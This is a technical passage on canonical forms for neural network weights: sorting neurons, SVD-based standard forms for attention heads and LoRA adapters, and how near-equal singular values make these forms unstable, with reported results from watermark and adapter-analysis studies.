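Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, also argues that sorting is unstable in wide layers because neurons often have close keys and most keys lack a natural margin. Two neurons with almost identical biases can change order after one step of gradient descent. Some methods sort neurons by their behaviour on sample inputs, such as their average output or how often they are active. Kutomanov considers these keys unstable too, because they depend on the sample and because a slight change to the weights can switch a neuron on or off for inputs near its threshold.

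### What one swap does

When two neurons swap ranks, their rows in the layer's weight matrix trade places, along with their biases and their columns in the next layer's matrix. This reordering doesn't change the function the network computes. But an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights now matches each number in those rows and columns with a number that belongs to a different neuron.

In the three-neuron example, the rule that makes the weights as small as possible puts the neurons in the order C, A, B, and C's sort key is only 0.020 larger than A's. Changing one of A's outgoing weights from 4 to 4.1 raises A's key from 3.344 to 3.371, which is above C's, so A and C swap places. The Euclidean distance between the canonical forms before and after the change is 14.7. If A and C had kept their places, it would be 0.06.

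An exact match would fail in both cases, because the changed weight alters some digits even without a swap. Rounding both canonical forms to a few digits before comparing them can remove many tiny errors, but it cannot undo a swap.

A swap matters more when the two neurons are more different. If we write each neuron as one list of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, swapping two neurons moves the canonical form by √2 times the distance between their lists. For A and C, this distance is 10.3. Neurons with almost identical lists usually have almost equal keys too, but these near-ties are harmless because swapping the neurons hardly changes the canonical form.

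Near-ties in sort keys are harmful when the neurons themselves are unlike. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) finds a similar pattern in networks where large fixed weights keep the neurons distinct. Swapping two neurons in these networks is very harmful when their fixed parts are far apart, in a metric that depends on the two neurons.

In a wide layer, most near-ties are probably of the harmful kind, because a sort key is a single number and contains little information about a neuron's thousands of weights. Two unrelated weight vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √2 apart after normalization. If six in ten of the 4,096 neurons change rank, as in the calculation above, the normalized incoming weights move by about 71 in total. Two unrelated layers of the same size would be about 91 apart. Key noise a thousand times smaller than the spread of the keys therefore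 puts a copy almost as far from the original as an unrelated layer would be.

A swap affects later layers if the next layer's sort key depends on the order of its inputs. Suppose the checker sorts by the first incoming weight, largest first, and two neurons p and q in the second layer receive the weights (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9) from the two highest-ranked neurons of the first layer, so p comes before q. If the two first-layer neurons swap, the first weights of p and q become 0.1 and 0.9, and q comes before p. Every other neuron in the second layer is also sorted by a different weight, so the whole layer can be reordered, which can then change the keys in the third.

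With this key, only a swap at the very top of the order has such an effect, because a swap lower down, such as between ranks 700 and 701, does not change the first weights. Swaps are also least likely at the top, because normally distributed keys are sparse in the tail. The two largest of 4,096 keys with standard deviation 0.1 are typically 0.03 apart, and noise of 0.0001 reverses them about once in 500 layers. The lexicographic key behaves almost the same way. A key that does not depend on the order of the inputs, such as the outgoing length or the largest weight, confines the effect of each swap to its own layer and the columns of the next matrix.

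Residual connections also spread the effect of a swap, because all the layers they join share one neuron order. One swap therefore moves rows or columns in every matrix that reads from or writes to the shared vector.

### Recovering the order under noise

Even after noise scrambles the ranks of a layer's neurons, the layer still contains almost all the information needed to tell them apart. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues showed this in *Find the Lady* (2023), in experiments on restoring the original order of reordered neurons. They wanted to make ownership marks in the weights readable again after someone reorders the neurons, and they assume that the checker has both the original model and the altered copy.

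They first used the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's weights as its sort key. They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier that they trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. In the first convolutional layer of the network's fourth block, the smallest gap between two neurons' keys was around 0.00001. As they quantized the weights to fewer bits, the ranking broke down before the classifier made more errors.

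They then looked for an artificial input to the layer that would make the neurons' outputs as different as possible, and ranked the neurons by the size of their outputs. The smallest gap between outputs was larger than 1, yet after only 1% of additional training, the ranking put just 10% of the neurons in their original places. A large gap does not preserve the order if the disturbance changes the keys by even more. Using a separate input for each neuron, one that activates it and suppresses the others, worked despite all the changes they tried, but the stored inputs took up more memory than the model.

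In an earlier method of this kind, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021, *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*) gave each neuron an identifying code. They generated 160 artificial inputs that each push every neuron's output close to either 0 or 2.5, so a neuron's 160 responses form a string of zeros and ones. The strings differ enough that up to 40% of the positions can flip without one neuron being mistaken for another. The codes restored the order of shuffled neurons with 98.4% accuracy on a layer of 128 neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% for codes from ordinary training images. Shuffling had reduced the success of four ownership checks to 0.0%, and the codes brought it back to between 95% and 99% in one set of tests.

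De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that this method never recovers all neurons and that Li and colleagues tested it only on early layers. They instead match each neuron in the original model to the neuron in the same layer of the copy whose weight vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the VGG-16 layer, every pair of different neurons had a weight similarity close to 0. Even two neurons whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the inputs tested had a weight similarity of −0.02.

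They tested the method on nine models, each time shuffling the neurons of the second-to-last layer and disturbing the weights in one of four ways:

- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 10 times that of the layer's weights.
- They continued training for 2% to 10% of the original number of epochs.
- They quantized the weights to between 16 and 2 bits.
- They set the smallest 90% to 99% of the weights to zero.

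The table shows the percentage of neurons that the method put back in their original places.

| Model (data) | Noise ×1 | Noise ×5 | Noise ×10 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 100 | 94.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 100 | 77.3 | 12.9 | 100 | 31.5 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 100 | 76.1 | 12.7 | 100 | 9.9 | 78.8 |
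| ViT-B/32 (ImageNet) | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
| MobileNetV3 (ImageNet) | 100 | 99.8 | 43.1 | 100 | 100 | 86.5 |
| DeepLab-v3 (Cityscapes) | 100 | 92.2 | 12.9 | 100 | 100 | 90.2 |
| YOLO-v5n (COCO) | 75.7 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 25.9 |
| DVC (UVG) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100 |

The first six models classify images, DeepLab-v3 labels the regions of street scenes, YOLO-v5n detects objects and DVC compresses video. Continued training did not change any neuron's position in any of the nine models.

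In most cases the disturbance ruined the model before the matching failed. At 4 bits, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of images, yet the method recovered all of its neurons. But noise of 10 times the weights' standard deviation raised DeepLab-v3's error only from 32.3% to 39.7%, while the method recovered just 12.9% of its neurons. With 99% of the layer's weights set to zero, ResNet-50's error rose from 23.9% to 32.6%, while recovery fell to 81.1%. De Sousa Trias and colleagues attribute the low errors after pruning in the ResNet and YOLO models to residual connections, which carry information around the damaged layer.

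A rough calculation shows why matching by cosine similarity works with much more noise than ranking does. If the noise is Ω times as large as the weights, the similarity between a neuron and its own noisy copy is about 1/√(1 + Ω²), which is 0.20 for Ω = 5. The similarity to an unrelated neuron is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√m for vectors of m weights. For m = 4,096 this is 0.016, and the largest of 4,096 such similarities is about 0.06, still far below 0.20. A sort key reduces each neuron to one number, and a small error in that number is enough to confuse the neuron with a neighbour. By the same calculation, matching should be harder when neurons have few weights. This may partly explain the poor results for YOLO-v5n, although De Sousa Trias and colleagues did not test it.

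Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a weight vector, so it stays the same if someone rescales a neuron's weights without compensating in the next layer. De Sousa Trias and colleagues show that such a change can stop a model from detecting pedestrians while all similarities stay at 1, and they recommend comparing the vectors' lengths too. In a ReLU network, a checker should normalize both models before comparing lengths.

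When several layers are out of order, the matching has to run from the input to the output, as sorting by the first weight does. But a mistake in one layer barely affects the matching in the next, because swapping two neurons moves only two of the m entries in each weight vector, which hardly changes the similarities when m is large. The experiments did not test this, since only one layer was out of order.

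## Putting attention heads into a standard form with the singular value decomposition

Sorting works for neurons because reordering and rescaling keep each neuron's weights together. In an attention head, changes that preserve the head's function can mix the columns of the query matrix, so there are no separate units to sort. This mixing does not change the query-key product, so a checker can compute the product and factor it into two matrices by a fixed rule.

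### What the mixing leaves unchanged

The matrices W_Q and W_K each have d rows and d_k columns, where d is the length of a token's vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves the query-key product M = W_Q W_Kᵀ unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. Similarly, for any invertible matrix B, replacing W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹ W_O leaves the value-output product N = W_V W_O unchanged.

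For nearly all weights, the converse also holds. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem from 2025 about two attention layers that compute the same function. If all their matrices have full rank d_k and no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product, then the layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and inserting matrices like A and B turns one layer into the other. The theorem has to exclude equal query-key products because two such heads produce the same attention pattern, so the layer depends only on the sum of their value-output products.

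Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, puts the freedom to choose A and B at 1/(2H) of the parameters in a layer with H heads. With 32 heads and d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about one million of 67 million weights. But a general choice of A and B changes all 67 million.

### The procedure

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes M as UΣVᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the columns v₁, v₂, … of V. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Written out, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with at most d_k terms. The checker then proceeds as follows:

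1. For each head, factor M = W_Q W_Kᵀ as UΣVᵀ, with the largest singular value first.
2. For each i, find the entry of uᵢ with the largest absolute value. If it is negative, flip the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ.
3. Set W_Q to UΣ^½ and W_K to VΣ^½, which means multiplying column i of U and V by √σᵢ.
4. Factor N = W_V W_O as U′Σ′V′ᵀ, fix the signs in the same way, and set W_V to U′Σ′^½ and W_O to Σ′^½V′ᵀ.
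5. Order the heads by an invariant, such as the size of M.

Step 2 is necessary because flipping uᵢ and vᵢ together does not change uᵢvᵢᵀ. The SVD therefore leaves one sign open per column, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible answers for d_k = 128. If the nonzero singular values are all different, these signs are the only choice left, and the result depends on M alone. (Repeated singular values leave more freedom, and the sign rule itself has ties, which the next section takes up.)

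The new matrices also lie in the orbit of the old ones if all d_k singular values are positive. The matrix A = W_KᵀVΣ^(−½) takes the old matrices to the new ones, since W_Q A = MVΣ^(−½) = UΣ^½. If W_Q or W_K lacks full rank, some singular value is zero and the formula for A divides by zero. The procedure still gives a head with the same scores, but both of its matrices now have a zero column. If only one of the old matrices lacked full rank, the result lies outside the orbit, because an invertible A cannot lower the rank of the other.

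Giving each factor the square root of Σ also minimizes the sum of the squared weights in W_Q and W_K over all choices of A, and the minimum is 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The corresponding rule for a ReLU network makes its weights as small as possible. Minimizing the sum does not determine a unique form, because applying the same rotation to the columns of both matrices leaves the sum unchanged. The SVD form fixes the rotation by requiring the columns to be perpendicular and ordered by length.

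Some heads also add a bias to the queries and to the keys. The query bias behaves like an extra row of W_Q, so the checker can append it to W_Q before starting. The key bias adds the same number to every score in a softmax, which Morrow proves has no effect. The checker can therefore set the key bias to zero if the head has no rotary position encoding.

### A cheaper route to the same factors

With d = 4,096, M has 16.8 million entries for every head. A checker can avoid computing it by using the QR factorization, which writes a matrix as a factor with perpendicular columns of length 1 times a small triangular factor. If W_Q = Q₁R₁ and W_K = Q₂R₂, then

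M = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ.

The core R₁R₂ᵀ is a d_k × d_k matrix, with 16,384 entries for d_k = 128. Its SVD, ÛΣV̂ᵀ, gives the singular values of M, and the singular vectors of M are the columns of U = Q₁Û and V = Q₂V̂. This works because multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ preserves lengths and right angles. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) proves it for low-rank adapters, whose factors have the same form. By the paper's operation counts, the QR route takes about 136 million steps for a head of this size, and the direct route takes about 2.1 billion.

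*W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) describes a form that needs no SVD. For a layer with a single head and d_k = d, one can set W_Q to the identity matrix and replace W_K with W_K W_Qᵀ, which is Mᵀ. This leaves no sign ambiguity. With several heads, W_Q has more rows than columns, so it can't be the identity. A checker could make its top d_k rows the identity by taking A as the inverse of that block. But if the block is close to singular, inverting it magnifies rounding errors, whereas the SVD form requires no inversion.

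### Two scrambled copies in numbers

The table lists the rows of each matrix for two copies of a head with d = d_k = 2. The copies look unrelated, and the Euclidean distance between them is 15.8.

| | Rows of W_Q | Rows of W_K |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | (5, −3), (10, 4) | (6, −2), (8, −11) |
| Second copy | (13, 5), (16, 10) | (2, 2), (11, −14) |
| Standard form of both | (8, −3), (6, 4) | (6, 4), (8, −3) |

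In both copies, the query-key product M has rows (36, 73) and (52, 36). For example, the entry 73 is 5·8 + (−3)·(−11) in the first copy and 13·11 + 5·(−14) in the second.

The eigenvalues of MMᵀ are 10,000 and 625, so the singular values of M are their square roots, 100 and 25. The directions for 100 are u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). For 25, they are u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). A program may instead return u₂ = (0.6, −0.8) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). The sign rule then flips both vectors, because the entry of u₂ with the largest absolute value is negative. Multiplying the first pair by √100 = 10 and the second by √25 = 5 gives the columns of the standard form, and the two copies then agree in all eight numbers.

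### Ordering the heads

Heads can be sorted by any of their invariants. The simplest is the Frobenius norm of M (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) lists others, including the eigenvalues of the query-key product and the singular values of the value-output product.

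Near-ties are rarer among heads than among neurons because a layer has far fewer heads. Under the assumptions that gave 2,670 inverted pairs among 4,096 neurons, a layer of 32 heads would have 0.16 inverted pairs on average. A model with 32 such layers would still have about five, and each would put all four matrices of both heads in the wrong places.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match heads between two models instead of ranking them. For each pair of heads, one from each model, they add the squared Frobenius distance between the query-key products to the one between the value-output products. They then choose the pairing of heads with the smallest total. Like matching neurons by cosine similarity, this needs both models at once. They treat the two products as the canonical representation of a head, which is simpler than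 factoring them. For d = 4,096 and d_k = 128, though, each product has 16 times as many entries as its two factors combined.

Theus and colleagues also describe a freedom that the procedure does not remove. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector does not change that value, so one can rotate all the token vectors by the same orthogonal matrix O and compensate in every matrix of the model. The learned scale factors of the normalization must first move into the matrix after it. The rotation turns each head's M into OᵀMO, which has the same singular values but rotated directions u and v, so two copies of a model that differ by such a rotation have different standard forms. Theus and colleagues estimate O in closed form by comparing the weights of both models.

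### Balancing only the norms

A weaker rule fixes only the relative scale of W_Q and W_K. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) considers only the changes that multiply W_Q by a positive number c and divide W_K by c. The rule divides W_Q by √(‖W_Q‖/‖W_K‖) and multiplies W_K by the same number, so that both have Frobenius norm √(‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖).

If both matrices are nonzero, exactly one positive c makes their norms equal, because scaling by c multiplies the ratio ‖W_Q‖/‖W_K‖ by c², so the ratio increases with c and equals 1 only once. If one matrix is zero, no c makes the norms equal, and if both are zero, every c does. Kim's algorithm skips pairs that contain a zero matrix.

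In the 2 × 2 example, balancing gives both matrices norm 13.6 in the first copy and 20.6 in the second, so the copies still differ. In the SVD form, each matrix has norm 11.2. Balancing gives the same result for copies that differ only by rescaling, but it does not undo a general mixing of columns. However, it also works for heads with rotary encoding and for the linear path of SwiGLU layers, which multiply the outputs of two linear maps entry by entry after applying an activation function to one of them.

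Kim wanted to make training independent of the scales. In one experiment, he trained a language model with 123.8 million parameters and then rescaled its pairs of matrices, more strongly in later layers. Rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more training steps, the rescaled model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the original. When Kim balanced the rescaled model at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards, it reached 20.85. On the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, balancing an original and a rescaled checkpoint at the restart made the two training runs identical.

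Rescaling attention matrices therefore changes a re-run of training, just as rescaling relu neurons does. Kim's theorem on identical restarts also requires the optimizer's running averages of past gradients to be rescaled to match, or to start at zero. The theorem covers only copies that differ by scale factors, so it does not apply to a general A.

Kim also tested a softer version that applies only part of the correction each time. This version is not canonical because two copies of a head with different norm ratios still have different ratios after the correction. With half the correction, for example, a ratio of 4 becomes 2 and a ratio of 9 becomes 3. Training does not reliably balance the norms either. In Pythia 410M, a public language model, the query and key norms came to differ during training by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers.

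### Rotary and grouped heads

With rotary position encoding, the scores between tokens at distance Δ depend on W_Q R(Δ) W_Kᵀ, where R(Δ) rotates each of d_k/2 planes at its own frequency, and A can only rotate and rescale within each plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that A would have more freedom if some planes had equal frequencies. The SVD of M still describes the product at distance zero, but its factors cannot be used as weights, because the A that produces them does not generally commute with R(Δ). If the first copy in the example is a rotary head, the top left entry of its score matrix at distance zero is 36 with either set of weights. After a quarter turn, this entry is −8 with the original weights and −50 with the SVD factors. A standard form for rotary heads must therefore work plane by plane. In each plane, a checker can rescale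 the pair of query columns and the pair of key columns so that the two pairs have equal norm, then rotate both pairs until the longest row of the query pair points in the positive first direction. The SVD form remains valid for values and outputs.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Morrow notes that each group then has one free transformation instead of one per head. Without rotary encoding, a checker can order the heads of a group, stack their query matrices into one tall matrix, and apply the procedure to it and the shared key matrix. The checker can do the same with the shared value matrix and the heads' output matrices, placed side by side.

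### Low-rank adapters as the test case

Researchers have tested the SVD form most directly on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of fine-tuning a large model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds an update ΔW = FG, where F has only r columns and G only r rows, with r often between 4 and 32. Replacing F by FS and G by S⁻¹G, for any invertible S, gives the same update. The value and output matrices of an attention head have the same freedom. People share many LoRA adapters, and a program that predicts an adapter's properties from F and G has to account for the many pairs that give the same update.

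Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, compared five ways of doing so. They trained 3,900 adapters for an image generator on pictures of celebrities, 2,046 on subsets of ten classes of images, and 2,000 for a language model on science questions. Four of the five methods feed an ordinary neural network with different inputs:

- The raw factors F and G.
- The factors after the rotation that brings them closest to a fixed template. This removes rotations but no other choices of S.
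- The singular values of FG alone.
- The full product FG.

The fifth method, GL-net, has layers whose outputs transform with S, so its final prediction does not depend on S. It uses learned matrices to shrink F to 32 rows and G to 32 columns, then makes its prediction from the product of the smaller matrices. The results on adapters held out from training were as follows.

| Predicted property (measure) | Raw factors | Rotated to template | Singular values | Full product | GL-net |
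|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between prompts and generated images (squared error, lower is better) | 0.988 | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.169 | 0.111 |
| Attributes of the celebrity (accuracy) | 72.4% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Image classes in the training data (accuracy) | 49.6% | 87.8% | 65.6% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Number of classes in the training data (accuracy) | 20.9% | 35.2% | 73.1% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
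| Text sources in the training data (accuracy) | 51.6% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Validation loss (R²) | 0.113 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy on science questions (R²) | 0.107 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.987 |

R² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains. The raw factors did worst on every task. In the first row, the network trained on them had an error of only 0.047 on its training adapters, so it had memorized their factors and learned little that carried over to new adapters.

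GL-net did best on four of the seven tasks, though it only narrowly beat the full product on three of those. Simpler inputs did best on the other three tasks. The singular values were far better at predicting how much data an adapter was trained on, probably because their size varies with the amount of data, as earlier work had found. They give little information about which classes the data contained. Putterman and colleagues point out that replacing F by −F keeps all the singular values but can ruin the fine-tuned model, so a checker cannot treat equal singular values as proof of equal updates. The full product contains everything about the update, but the network that takes it as input ran out of memory at the largest model sizes they tried, which went up to 175 billion parameters.

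In W2T, Han and colleagues put the adapters into canonical form and then process them with standard transformers. For each adapted matrix, they compute the SVD of ΔW by the QR route, with a fixed rule for order and signs. Each singular value and its two directions become one input token. One transformer combines the tokens of each matrix, weighting them by singular value, and a second combines the matrices of the whole adapter. W2T keeps the singular values separate instead of splitting them between the two factors.

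They tested W2T on rank-8 adapters for an image generator and a language model. They compared it with GL-net and with three networks that read the raw factors: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The first three columns give the area under the ROC curve, and the last gives the average error, in percentage points, in predicting an adapter's accuracy on a set of science questions.

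| Method | Emotions in the training text | Celebrity attributes | Bird attributes | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, raw factors | 0.494 | 0.516 | 0.478 | 1.29 |
| Convolutional network, raw factors | 0.518 | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.89 |
| Vision transformer, raw factors | 0.498 | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.77 |
| GL-net | 0.478 | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.43 |
| W2T | 0.613 | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.32 |

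W2T was best in every column, but its lead over GL-net on celebrity attributes is negligible, and 0.613 for emotions is not far above guessing. The two methods also differ in both how they handle the freedom and which network they use. An ablation on the celebrity adapters separates these differences. When Han and colleagues kept W2T's transformers but fed them the raw factors, the scores fell close to those of the other raw-factor methods. Removing either of the two transformer stages lowered the scores much less.

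They also trained W2T to predict accuracy on one set of science questions, then used it to search 1,296 adapters for those trained on the same task as a query adapter. W2T scored 65.7 out of 100 for ranking, GL-net 44.0, and plain cosine similarity between raw factors 35.7. On a set of mathematics problems, cosine similarity scored higher than W2T, 33.4 to 25.0.

All these adapters came from separate training runs, so the scores measure how well a program can read a collection of different models. Han and colleagues also ran one test that resembles the problem of detecting a disguised copy. They multiplied the factors of each adapter by random invertible matrices of increasing strength, 30 times at each strength. W2T's internal summary of the adapter hardly changed and its predictions stayed the same with the SVD form, but both changed sharply with the raw factors.

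In 32-bit arithmetic, the QR route and a direct SVD of the same update gave singular values that typically differed by about 0.000003. The QR route was about 93 times faster. Two scrambled copies of one adapter should differ by similar rounding errors, so a checker needs to match them within a tolerance even when nobody has deliberately disturbed the weights.

W2T assumes that the adapter comes as a separate file. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model by storing W + FG, F and G are no longer stored separately. A checker who has the base model can subtract W and take the SVD of the difference, which should have only r singular values clearly above the rounding errors.

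## When singular values repeat or nearly repeat

The standard form of an attention head is unique only if the singular values of its query-key and value-output products are positive and all different. If two are equal, the head has infinitely many standard forms. If two are nearly equal, the form is unique, but rounding the weights can change it a lot.

### What the decomposition leaves open

If the singular values of M = UΣVᵀ are positive and all different, only the joint sign of each pair of directions uᵢ and vᵢ is open, and the sign rule fixes it. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, describe what happens when several values are equal. Suppose k of them equal σ, and let U_C and V_C hold the corresponding columns of U and V. Together these columns contribute σU_CV_Cᵀ to M. For any k × k rotation or reflection Q, the columns of U_CQ and V_CQ contribute

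σ(U_CQ)(V_CQ)ᵀ = σU_CQQᵀV_Cᵀ = σU_CV_Cᵀ,

because QQᵀ is the identity. The directions in the group can therefore turn freely, as long as both sides turn together. A pair of equal values leaves one angle open, and a group of ten leaves 45.

For example, suppose the query-key product of a head with d = d_k = 2 is 25 times the identity matrix. One standard form has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) in both W_Q and W_K. Another has the rows (4, −3) and (3, 4) in both. Both satisfy the sign rule, and the distance between them is 6.3.

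Kanavati and colleagues point out that computed singular values are almost never exactly equal, so a program may keep returning the same rotation. Running the procedure twice on one file would then reveal no problem. But a scrambled copy of the head has different rounding errors, which can lead the program to a different rotation.

### How far values and directions can move

Let E be the change that a disturbance makes to M. Its size ‖E‖ (the spectral norm) is its largest singular value, which is the most that E can lengthen a vector of length 1. Weyl's inequality limits how far the singular values can move:

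|σᵢ(M + E) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖E‖.

The sorted list of singular values is therefore always stable. The directions can move much further. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a convenient form of a theorem by Wedin (1972). Let U_r hold the first r columns of U, and U′_r the first r columns after the disturbance. If ‖E‖ is less than about 0.29 times the gap σ_r − σ_{r+1}, then

‖U′_rR − U_r‖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ_r − σ_{r+1})

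for the best choice of rotation R, and the same bound holds for V. With r = 1, the left side is the distance that the top direction moves, once the signs agree. Davis and Kahan had proved the corresponding result for eigenvectors of symmetric matrices in 1970.

Wedin's original theorem uses the gap between singular values of the disturbed matrix and those of the undisturbed one, a choice that *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) criticizes. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value moves by more than ‖E‖, so the bound can be restated using only the gap in the undisturbed matrix, as in the version above.

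A 2 × 2 example shows how large the effect is. Let

M = [[1 + e, d], [d, 1]].

For d = 0, the singular values are 1 + e and 1, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). To find the directions for other d, we turn the axes by an angle θ. The off-diagonal entry then becomes d·cos 2θ − (e/2)·sin 2θ, which is zero when tan 2θ = 2d/e. The directions therefore turn by

θ = ½·arctan(2d/e).

The table shows the effect of d for e = 0.001.

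| d | Turn of both directions | Distance a unit vector moves | Change in each singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.6° | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.0001 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 31.7° | 0.55 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 43.6° | 0.74 | 0.0095 |

In the third row, no entry of M has changed by more than 0.001, but a unit vector has moved by 0.55. If M is the query-key product of a head, the standard forms of W_Q and W_K together move by 1.09, while M moves by 0.0014. For d = 0.0001, Wedin's bound gives 0.2, twice the actual movement. For d = 0.001, the disturbance is as large as the gap, so the theorem gives no bound.

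A slightly different disturbance can turn the directions by 45 degrees, no matter how small it is. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives the example of a diagonal matrix with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Changing it to [[1, ε], [ε, 1]] turns the top direction from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) for every positive ε below 1. The angle stays the same as ε shrinks because the gap between the singular values shrinks along with the disturbance.

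Wedin's bound covers the worst possible E, and rounding errors are usually less harmful than that. To first order, the disturbance adds the following multiple of u_j to uᵢ:

(σᵢ·u_jᵀEvᵢ + σ_j·uᵢᵀEv_j) / (σᵢ² − σ_j²).

When σᵢ and σ_j are close, this is about the average of u_jᵀEvᵢ and uᵢᵀEv_j, divided by the gap. If the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix E are independent random numbers with standard deviation η, ‖E‖ is about 128η, but each of the two terms is only about η. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) reports that the gap is smaller than ‖E‖ in many applications, so the classical theorem does not apply, and cites sharper bounds for random disturbances of low-rank matrices. Even for random E, the gap remains in the denominator.

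The same denominator causes trouble in training networks that contain an eigendecomposition. In *Robust Differentiable SVD*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers that decompose the covariance matrix of their internal features. The derivatives of the eigenvectors contain the factor 1/(λᵢ − λ_j) for each pair of eigenvalues. Training failed in more than half of the attempts with 4 × 4 matrices and in all attempts with larger ones. In their simulations with random covariance matrices, larger matrices were more likely to have two eigenvalues within 0.001 of each other.

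### Crossing values, flipped signs and near-zero values

The standard form can also jump when the order of two singular values changes. Suppose M has 1.001 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the first entry falls to 0.999, the direction (0, 1) has the larger singular value, so it moves to the first column and (1, 0) moves to the second. *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD* (Choy, 2026) describes this swap. The standard forms of W_Q and W_K together move by 2.8, although M changes by only 0.002 and neither direction turns.

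Two singular values are rarely exactly equal. In the 2 × 2 example, this requires e and d to both be zero. Suppose the off-diagonal entries are 0.00001 while the first entry falls from 1.001 to 0.999. The two singular values come within 0.00002 of each other and then separate, while the top direction turns continuously from 0.6 to 89.4 degrees. Apart from signs, the standard form ends up almost the same as if the singular values had crossed exactly.

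The sign rule can also fail, even when the singular values are well separated. It makes the entry of uᵢ with the largest absolute value positive, so it leaves uᵢ = (0.708, −0.706) unchanged. If a small disturbance turns the direction to (0.706, −0.708), the rule flips it to (−0.706, 0.708). The direction has moved by 0.003, but its standard form has moved by 2. This happens only if the two entries with the largest absolute values have opposite signs, because otherwise the rule gives the same sign whichever one it uses.

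For a rough estimate of how often this happens, suppose the 4,096 entries of uᵢ behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/64. The two largest absolute values are then about 0.004 apart on average. A random error of 0.0001 in every entry turns the direction by only 0.4 degrees, but it flips the sign of about 0.7% of such directions, or roughly one in a head with 128 directions.

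*Laplacian Canonization* (2023) uses essentially the same sign rule for eigenvectors of graphs and extends it to exact ties. If two entries tie for the largest absolute value, it makes their sum positive. This resolves the tie when the two entries have the same sign. It does not help with near-ties, because if the entries differ even slightly, the larger one alone determines the sign. A checker could use another rule, such as making the sum of all entries positive, but then the sign can flip when the sum is near zero.

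If the checker has a reference model, the signs are easy to fix. *ISO* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models with their base model, chooses the sign of each pair of directions so that the new uᵢ has a positive dot product with the base model's uᵢ. Without this step, a direction that has barely changed can appear to have moved a distance of about 2. The method fails only if the direction has turned by about 90 degrees, as it does when two singular values swap order. It does not undo rotations among directions that share a singular value, as *ISO* states.

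The fourth failure occurs when singular values are near zero. If σᵢ is exactly zero, then σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is zero whatever the directions are, so uᵢ and vᵢ can rotate independently. If σᵢ is smaller than the disturbance, the disturbance mostly determines its directions. Column i of W_Q in the standard form has length √σᵢ, so a small σᵢ gives a short column, but the square root also magnifies small errors. An error of 0.000001 in M can turn a zero singular value into 0.000001, which adds a column of length 0.001 with an arbitrary direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a checker who uses it to compare directions gives an arbitrary direction as much weight as the most important one.

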